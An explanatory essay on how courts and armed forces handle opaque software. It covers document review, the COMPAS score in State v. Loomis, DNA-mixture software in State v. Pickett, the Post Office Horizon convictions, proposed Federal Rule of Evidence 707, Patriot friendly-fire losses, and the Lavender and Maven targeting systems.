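A borrower who suspects a mistake in a credit decision usually has to look for it alone. In a court case, the other side's lawyers have a motive to find mistakes, and they can demand documents, hire experts and question witnesses under oath. If such challenges make professionals wary of opaque tools, lawyers should be among the most wary.

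Lawyers and judges object to some opaque tools and not others. US lawyers routinely let software decide which of a company's emails they will read. Some judges consult a risk score with a secret formula when they sentence people, although Wisconsin's supreme court requires written warnings to accompany such scores. Defence lawyers have fought much harder against programs that link their clients to a DNA sample.

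### Ranking documents before trial

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. This stage, called discovery, can involve millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from these labels to rank the rest by likely relevance. The lawyers read down from the top and stop when they are finding few relevant documents.

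Lawyers using a document review program want to know its recall, which is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. They can estimate this by sampling the documents they didn't read, and nobody needs to know why the program ranked one email above another.

Suppose a company has a million documents. Its lawyers read the 150,000 that the program ranked highest and find 60,000 relevant ones. They then read a random sample of 2,400 from the other 850,000, and 24 of these, or 1%, are relevant. That suggests they missed about 8,500 documents, so

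$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{found}}{\text{found}+\text{missed}}=\frac{60{,}000}{60{,}000+8{,}500}\approx 88\%.$$

Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be from 83% to 92%. The estimate also depends on the lawyers' judgement of what is relevant. If they misunderstand the case, they will train the program badly and then mark its results by the same mistaken standard.

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was the first published US ruling to approve computer-assisted document review. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations firm, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. MSL's lawyers proposed to train the software over seven rounds and then check a random sample of 2,399 documents it had rejected. They also agreed to show the women's lawyers the documents used for training, including irrelevant ones,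 unless they were legally privileged.

The women's lawyers objected that there was no standard for deciding whether the method was reliable, and cited the rules on expert evidence. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck replied that those rules govern what a jury may hear, not how a party searches its files. But he rejected MSL's plan to stop after the top 40,000 documents, because nobody could choose a sensible stopping point before seeing the results. In an earlier article, he had written that he was "less interested in the science behind the 'black box'" than in whether the software found relevant documents.

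Keyword searches and manual review also missed many relevant documents. In a 1985 study, lawyers who used keyword searches thought they had found three-quarters of the relevant documents but had found about a fifth. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack reported in 2011 that technology-assisted review found 77% of relevant documents on average, compared with 59% for people who read everything. In 2015, Judge Andrew Peck wrote that courts would plainly allow a party to use technology-assisted review if it wanted to.

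Opacity does little harm in document review because the ranking is not evidence. If the program finds an incriminating email, the jury can read it and its author can testify about it. The main danger is that the 12% of relevant documents the search missed include the email that would have decided the case. High recall cannot rule that out, though the other side can ask for a further search if it has grounds to suspect a gap.

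With generative models, lawyers can describe in writing what makes a document relevant instead of marking thousands of examples. The model classifies each document and can add a short reason. That reason may help a reviewer, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lawyers can still estimate recall by sampling, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the software works.

It is less clear what lawyers should show the other side. The written instructions now guide the review much as training documents did in *Da Silva Moore*, but they may reveal a lawyer's thinking about the case. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California protected the prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT before suing. That ruling was not about document review, but lawyers could make a similar argument for keeping their review instructions private.

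### The COMPAS score and *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. It combines a person's criminal record with answers to a questionnaire and gives scores from 1 to 10. The scores rank the person against a comparison group, so a 9 does not mean a 90% chance of reoffending. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, kept secret how much weight each input gets.

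In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned this rating, his record and the seriousness of the crime when sentencing him to six years in prison.

Loomis argued on appeal that the sentence violated his right to due process. He said he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the method was secret. He also argued that the score described groups of people with similar characteristics, when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that it took his sex into account.

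The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in 2016. The inputs came from public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could check them and dispute the score. The judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. The court also thought accounting for sex made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women.

But the court limited what judges may do with COMPAS. They may use it to help decide whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must also warn the judge that:

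- the developer's secrecy prevents disclosure of how it weighs the factors;
- the scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies suggest that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk;
- its developers designed it for decisions by prison and probation officials, not for sentencing.

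A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that these warnings were unlikely to do much good, because they don't indicate how strong the criticisms are. A judge who reads that a score may be biased still doesn't know whether to adjust it by one point or ignore it. It is also hard to tell whether a score influenced the length of a sentence when the judge has listed other reasons.

The court's main answer to the secrecy complaint was that Loomis could check the inputs. Checking them was of limited help to Glenn Rodríguez, who had a strong record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score when New York's parole board refused to release him in 2016. He discovered that an official had answered one of the questions wrongly. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, he could not show how much the mistake mattered because he didn't know what weight that answer carried.

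Secrecy of this kind may add little accuracy. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, and found that it correctly predicted whether people would reoffend about 65% of the time. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well. The opacity of COMPAS was shallow in Müller's terms, and a court or legislature could have ended it by requiring disclosure.

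### People whose reoffending nobody can observe

Accuracy figures for risk scores have another weakness, the problem of selective labels, which also affects credit models. The problem is easiest to see in bail decisions, where a judge decides who goes home before trial. Researchers can find out whether released defendants were arrested again, but not what detained defendants would have done if released.

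Suppose that 1,000 defendants receive a high or low risk score, with these results:

| Score | Defendants | Released | Released and rearrested | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 450 | 90 (20%) | 50 |
| High | 500 | 150 | 75 (50%) | 350 |

The records don't prove that people with high scores are more dangerous on the whole, because outcomes are missing for 350 of the 500 high-scorers. Among people who were released, those with high scores were rearrested two and a half times as often as those with low scores. But the true rate for the whole high-scoring group could be anywhere from 15% (75 out of 500), if none of the 350 would have been rearrested, to 85%, if all of them would have been. The same calculation gives a range of 18% to 28% for the low-scoring group, so the high-scoring group's true rate could be the lower of the two.

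That extreme is unlikely, but it's hard to guess how far off the 50% figure is, or in which direction. A larger study of released defendants would not settle this. Judges may have released the high-scorers who seemed safest in court, in which case those they detained are riskier than the figure suggests. They may also have detained people who were no more dangerous but couldn't afford bail.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem with data from New York City, where defendants were assigned roughly at random to judges who differed in leniency. If a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one releases 80%, the researchers can take the people the lenient judge released and have an algorithm choose more of them to detain, until only 80% of the original group remain free. The people who remain were all actually released, so their outcomes are known and can be compared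 with the strict judge's results. The team estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 25% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 42% without increasing crime.

The method provides no evidence about defendants whom even lenient judges detain. The problem is milder in sentencing because most prisoners are eventually released, though by then they are older, and prison may have made them more or less likely to reoffend. Arrest records are also an imperfect measure of crime, since they depend partly on where the police look.

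### DNA mixtures and *State v. Pickett*

A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people, some of it so faint that parts of their profiles are missing. Conventional analysis often can't tell whether a suspect contributed to such a mixture. Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how well the data fit each possibility and reports a likelihood ratio:

$$LR=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{an unrelated person contributed instead})}.$$

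A ratio of one million means the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. A ratio below 1 favours the suspect.

The result can depend heavily on the program's assumptions. Take a simplified case with DNA from only one person. At one site the test detects a single genetic variant, A, which makes up 10% of the copies in the population. The suspect has one copy of A and one of another variant, B, so the suspect can be the source only if the test failed to detect B. If the test misses any given copy with probability $d$, and there is no contamination, the ratio for this site is

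$$LR=\frac{d(1-d)}{0.01(1-d^2)+0.18\,d(1-d)}.$$

The denominator covers unrelated people who could have produced the same result, namely the 1% with two copies of A and the 18% with one. If $d$ is 0.01, the ratio is 0.84, which slightly favours the suspect. If $d$ is 0.3, it is 4.5. Analysts multiply the ratios from independent sites, so five sites like this one would give 0.42 if $d$ is 0.01 and about 1,800 if $d$ is 0.3. Real programs estimate quantities like $d$ from the data, but a program that is accurate on most samples could still get them wrong for a particular swab.

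In *State v. Pickett*, a murder case in New Jersey, prosecutors wanted to use results from the program TrueAllele linking Corey Pickett to a gun and a ski mask. The defence asked for the source code so its own experts could examine it before the court decided whether the software was reliable enough to use.

The prosecution and TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, replied that dozens of validation studies supported the program and that courts elsewhere had accepted it. They argued that the best test was to run it on samples whose contributors were known, and that anyone could study its published equations. They also said that the code was a trade secret and that reading its roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take more than eight years. The company offered a limited inspection, but the defence considered the terms unworkable.

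The defence pointed out that people connected with the developer had taken part in many of the studies. A program may also fail to do what its published equations describe, as had happened with other DNA software. In a federal case in New York, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered disclosure of the code for a program the city's laboratory had written, and a defence expert found that it sometimes dropped data in a way the laboratory had not disclosed. Coding errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, had affected 60 cases in Queensland, Australia.

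In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to give the defence the source code and related records for a company's forensic software, under a protective order. The court reasoned that the defence needed independent access to challenge the software properly, and that confidentiality rules could protect the company's business.

Cybergenetics reasonably argued that reading code is a poor way to measure accuracy. For many challenges, a working copy of the program would be more useful, because an expert could change an assumption such as $d$ and see how much the ratio changed. But a working copy wouldn't necessarily reveal that the program was discarding data without reporting it. The defence could need the code or the working copy, and it can't know which until it has examined the program.

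### What cross-examination adds to an error rate

An error rate averaged over many cases may not apply to the one in court. Suppose a laboratory tests its software on 1,000 known mixtures and the software wrongly includes someone in five of them, an error rate of 0.5%. If only 20 of the mixtures were as faint and complex as the one at trial, and all five errors were among those 20, the relevant rate is 25%. To ask for the right figure, the opposing party needs to know what makes the tool fail.

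In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology considered DNA mixture software well supported only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the DNA. In a New York murder case that year, TrueAllele's analysis gave no statistical support for a link to the defendant, Nick Hillary, but STRmix's did. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was acquitted. Even if both programs had excellent records overall, someone had to work out which result was wrong for that sample.

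Lawyers ask human experts what data they left out, which assumptions their conclusions depend on, and whether another explanation would fit the facts. They want to show that this particular opinion is wrong, even if the expert is usually right. Software can't answer such questions, so the opponent needs records, access to the program, or a witness who understands it. A loan applicant who can get a refusal explained is in a somewhat similar position, but a defendant's lawyers may also have to persuade a jury.

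### The Post Office Horizon convictions

In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of people after prosecutors relied on software that the defence could not properly challenge. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most Post Office branches, and they had to make good any money missing from their accounts. From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed unexplained shortfalls, the Post Office often treated them as theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them by the Post Office itself.

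Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as ineffective and burdensome. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence for Horizon.

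Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more of Horizon's data to help show that the software could have caused her shortfall. The court let the trial go ahead without everything her lawyers wanted, and in 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others.

By then, 555 claimants had won a civil case against the Post Office. Their experts had been able to study Fujitsu's records of known errors, and in 2019 the judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. An expert for the Post Office had used statistics to argue that bugs could explain very little of the claimants' losses, but the judge rejected this argument.

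A low error rate in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, was weak evidence that a sub-postmaster was guilty. Suppose, for illustration, that Horizon wrongly reports a shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly accounts, and that a sub-postmaster steals money in another one of every 10,000. Horizon is then right about 99.99% of accounts, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false, and prosecutors look only at accounts with reported shortfalls. Court outcomes didn't expose the errors either, because a conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon had been right.

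The Horizon disaster came from poor software, withheld information and a legal rule that left defendants to find the faults. It had little to do with uninterpretable algorithms, since Horizon was conventional software that Fujitsu's engineers could inspect. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose material such as logs of known errors. If this material gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove that the errors had not affected the evidence.

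An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024 but did not change the presumption. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on reforming it. Courts use computer records constantly, so a rule strict enough to have exposed Horizon could delay routine cases that depend on text messages or breath tests.

### Federal Rule of Evidence 707

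American federal courts already check software when an expert witness relies on it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to find it more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body that drafts changes to the rules, describes two cases in which experts failed to meet this standard because of their software.

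In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware, a damages expert used two commercial tools to judge how important certain patents were. The judge rejected one tool's scores because the expert couldn't explain how it calculated them. The expert did understand the other tool, but the judge rejected its results too, because the expert had given equal weight to all its inputs, such as the number of inventors on a patent, without any reason to think they reflected a patent's value.

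In *Matter of Weber*, an expert had checked a calculation with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't remember the prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. The New York court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time it repeated the same prompt. A lawyer might tolerate some inconsistency in a document search because they can use a sample to estimate how many relevant documents were missed. The expert in *Weber* had no such evidence of accuracy.

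Rule 702 does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition search but does not know how the system works. The rule against hearsay probably doesn't help, because its remedy is to cross-examine the source of a statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

The committee began work on a new rule in November 2024. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave a program's conclusions about DNA as an example of the evidence it might cover. Proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments. The Justice Department cast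 the only vote against publishing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

Of the 59 written public comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad a term. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, liked the rule's goals but warned that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

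The Justice Department argued that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could handle it with their existing powers. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which might not need an expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers who someone's associates are. A human analyst who drew those inferences would have to satisfy Rule 702.

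### Whether tests can replace an expert

Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to vouch for it. Some wanted to require an expert every time. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that AI systems might one day validate themselves. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports a concern that experts on complex systems are expensive, which puts parties with little money at a disadvantage.

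The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, prepared three new versions:

| Version | Expert needed to get the evidence admitted | Expert needed at trial |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No |
| Two | Ordinarily, but other proof may be enough in exceptional circumstances | No |
| Three | Yes | Yes |

Capra's memorandum includes an argument from an article by Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney for accepting tests in place of an explanation. They borrow a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather board an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no explanation. Feigenson and Carney would admit forensic results from an opaque model if independent tests showed that it was accurate and consistent. But they found little independent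 testing of AI used in the justice system, partly because companies keep their code secret.

The aircraft comparison works well for deciding whether to use a tool, but less well for a defendant, who is in the position of someone investigating a crash. A record of 100 safe flights makes a fault less likely, but it doesn't show whether there was a fault on the flight that crashed.

The committee preferred Version Two. It covers evidence produced by artificial intelligence rather than "machine-generated" evidence, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires a party to give the other side reasonable notice. The party must normally also provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, a judge may accept other proof. The draft's explanatory note suggests convincing validation tests and objective studies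 that show a low error rate.

The note also says that when nobody can explain a system's results, judges should usually find that the system has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. The "explanation" the rule asks for can therefore be an account of how developers built and tested a neural network, without reasons for the particular output.

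Under the note, judges should also consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether the system was tested in circumstances sufficiently similar to those of the case, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They should also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, for instance through research licences. A defence team with such a licence could do some of what Pickett's lawyers wanted to do with the source code.

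Under Version Two, once a judge has admitted the evidence, the party can present it to the jury without an expert, so the opponent may have nobody to question. The note acknowledges that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern". It suggests that opponents could call their own experts or point to inconsistent outputs, and that judges could warn jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable. As *Loomis* showed, such warnings don't tell people how much to discount a result. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asks whether anyone can meaningfully test the evidence at trial under these conditions.

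On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707 for now. The changes were large enough to need another round of public comment, and members first wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to a notice from the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026). It planned to discuss Version Two and a possible rule on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a project held up by worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it.

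## Automatic defence and target selection in the military

A defendant's lawyers can challenge software before a court relies on it, but people whom software proposes as military targets have no such chance and may be dead before anyone discovers a mistake. Armed forces nevertheless accept some weapons that select targets and fire without a person approving each shot. Most of these weapons defend against incoming missiles. Software that suggests which people or buildings to attack meets much more resistance, even when an officer makes the final decision.

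### Why armed forces let machines shoot down missiles

The US Army's Patriot system tracks airborne objects with radar, classifies them and launches interceptors at threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that defending against ballistic missiles is too fast and complicated for people to take part directly. If many missiles arrive together, having to approve every shot may overwhelm operators. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, otherwise criticises how the Army used automation.

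Ballistic missiles are also relatively easy to define. They fly at speeds and along paths that few other objects share, and they carry no passengers. A defence system can classify one without inferring anything about a person's identity, loyalties or intentions.

The results of an engagement also come quickly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success.

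Patriot crews, like pilots who receive a collision alert, have little time to ask for reasons. But pilots are aboard one of the aircraft at risk, whereas a Patriot crew's mistake can kill people in an aircraft who don't know they are being targeted.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrowed to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

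The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited information about the surrounding air traffic. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

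US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the Tornado's failed equipment. It concluded that the crew that shot the jet down had followed the rules and fired in perceived self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Patriot crew lacked both an explanation of the system's output and evidence from outside the system. A list of the criteria that the Tornado had met might have made the crew more suspicious of that output, since a descending aircraft with a broken transponder could also meet those criteria. Information about friendly flights nearby would probably have helped more.

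On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Accounts of the cause differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered a launch.

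Hawley believes that radar interference created a false track and that there was no missile. After the Tornado loss, commanders had kept launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising that a battery in automatic mode would then fire by itself. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

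Under either account, agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If two systems each make a certain mistake once in 1,000 cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will make it once in a million. But if the same interference or faulty rule misleads both, they may agree on the wrong answer nearly every time.

Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on two of the roughly 41,000 sorties the coalition flew in 30 days, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements in total, so these two made up 18% of them. The Defense Science Board pointed out that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

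The design of the automatic mode made this worse. According to Hawley, engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where it had to distinguish missiles from many friendly aircraft, a case of distribution shift. The Army had some warning of this and advised against using the automatic mode when Patriot entered service in 1984, but success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made commanders more confident.

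After the second loss, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Units then needed specific approval for each engagement, which often takes longer than a ballistic missile attack allows. The Army later added more oversight and taught crews that the system could be wrong. Trainees now learn how to query Patriot to confirm or challenge a classification, which makes the system somewhat less opaque to them. In 2017, Hawley still thought the training was too short, and similar errors were still happening in operational tests.

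The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification of friendly aircraft and better links between air-defence systems. It did not recommend giving up automatic missile defence, and the inquiries treated the losses as reasons to restrict and improve it.

Friendly fire remains a danger in air defence. In December 2024, a US cruiser apparently shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea, Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both pilots ejected safely.

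### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to select targets in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

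The officers said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for similar people among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100, and commanders set the rating above which someone became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or finding out why someone was listed. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male.

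The IDF, Israel's military, denied this account. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. The IDF also denied using AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It said analysts must independently verify every target and commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

Some evidence does not depend on anonymous officers. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The lecturer described a machine learning tool for "finding new terrorists" that the unit first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology. The lecturer's account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement, unless the military had stopped using the tool.

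The lecture shows that the military had built a tool for rating people, but not how officers used it after October 2023. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used such tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

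Israel has been more open about the Gospel, a tool that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the tool speeds up targeting while reducing civilian casualties, and critics' response that the claim is unproven. In November 2023 the IDF acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a magazine article archived by the AI Incident Database.

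More recent reporting suggests that political pressure for targets came before the heavy use of AI. According to Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), which summarises a new +972 investigation, the head of the army told ministers 48 hours into the war that it had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. In that investigation, Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, commanders may have valued the software partly because it supplied a justification for each strike, even though it gave them no reasons they could examine.

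### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of the people on a list of 37,000 did not belong there, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Gaza had more than two million residents who were not militants, so the tool would still have had a low error rate among them, wrongly marking fewer than one in 500.

The true number could be quite different, because the 90% figure comes from one sample taken at one time. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions. The last two rows use invented figures.

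| Assumption | People wrongly listed |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10% of the list is wrong | 3,700 |
| A sample of 300 found 10% wrong, with normal sampling error (7% to 14%) | 2,600 to 5,200 |
| 10% of the first 20,000 are wrong, and 30% of another 17,000 whom officers add by lowering the threshold | 7,100 |
| 10% have no link to Hamas, and another 10% work only for its civilian services | 7,400 |

The third row matters because the army's threshold changed. An officer told Abraham that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when it didn't have enough targets. A higher proportion of those people would probably have been misidentified, so a test at the original threshold would no longer apply.

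The fourth row concerns what the staff counted as correct. According to Abraham, they checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they could have counted a civilian as correctly identified.

None of these figures estimates how many people died. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and the sources disagree about how long it bombed low-ranking suspects in their homes. The error rate also leaves out relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on suspects. Two sources said that early in the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking suspect. The IDF denies approving strikes by category.

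Neither side has published an error rate for human analysts, which would be useful for comparison. One officer said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. His concern about human judgement in wartime is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Lavender was more accurate than a careful analyst.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. It uses image recognition to mark possible military equipment and helps staff manage a strike, from detecting the target to attacking it. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting team of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

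Published evidence on Maven's accuracy is sparse. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. These figures don't separate missed tanks from false alarms, and the software may have improved since. But they show that an average measured in good weather could badly mislead a commander fighting in winter.

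An analyst can check a tank that software has marked by looking at the image, as a radiologist can examine a marked area on a mammogram. A ranking of targets is harder to check because it may depend on many sources and on assumptions about what matters. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, had suggested and prioritised hundreds of targets while the US planned its attack on Iran. Reuters reported the same month that the Pentagon planned to make Maven an official long-term programme. Neither report gave an error rate for these suggestions.

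### Why strikes provide little feedback

After a strike, armed forces may carry out a battle damage assessment to find out what they hit and whether the attack achieved its purpose. Images can show that a building has collapsed, but seldom who was inside. Even a confirmed death doesn't establish that the person was a lawful target, which depends on what they did and which organisation they belonged to.

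According to Abraham's sources, the IDF stopped these assessments for low-ranking suspects marked by AI in order to save time. Officers often didn't know whether the intended person had died or how many others had. If that is accurate, the army gave up much of the information it needed to check whether the 90% figure still held.

More assessments would not fully solve the problem, because investigators may rely on the same intelligence that put someone on the list. Suppose a man is listed because he uses a phone that once belonged to a militant. If an analyst later identifies his body from the phone's record, the strike will appear to have killed a militant. Similarly, convictions that relied on data from the Post Office's Horizon software seemed to show that the software had been right.

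Missile defence provides better feedback than target selection because the main question is what an object physically was, which radar and wreckage can show. An air force will also notice if one of its own aircraft is missing. A family in Gaza who lost someone to a mistaken strike may know that he was a civilian, but they have no dependable way to get that fact into the army's records.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

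International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, sets three main requirements for an attack:

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
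- **Precautions:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and take feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians.

A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules. It also requires attackers to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but both accept the basic principles as binding.

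None of the rules expressly requires software to give reasons. The dispute is over whether a commander can comply with the rules without knowing those reasons. Human Rights Watch argues that tools like Lavender reverse the presumption of civilian status by treating suspicious patterns as grounds for attack. These patterns can include being in a chat group with a suspect or often changing phones, which many civilians do in a war. Human Rights Watch also thinks users should be able to see how a tool reached its output and which data it used.

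*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that finds the IDF's Lavender software violates humanitarian law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports similar criticism and the IDF's reply that its procedures require individual checks. Much of this disagreement is about facts. If analysts independently verified every target, the software's opacity would matter much less.

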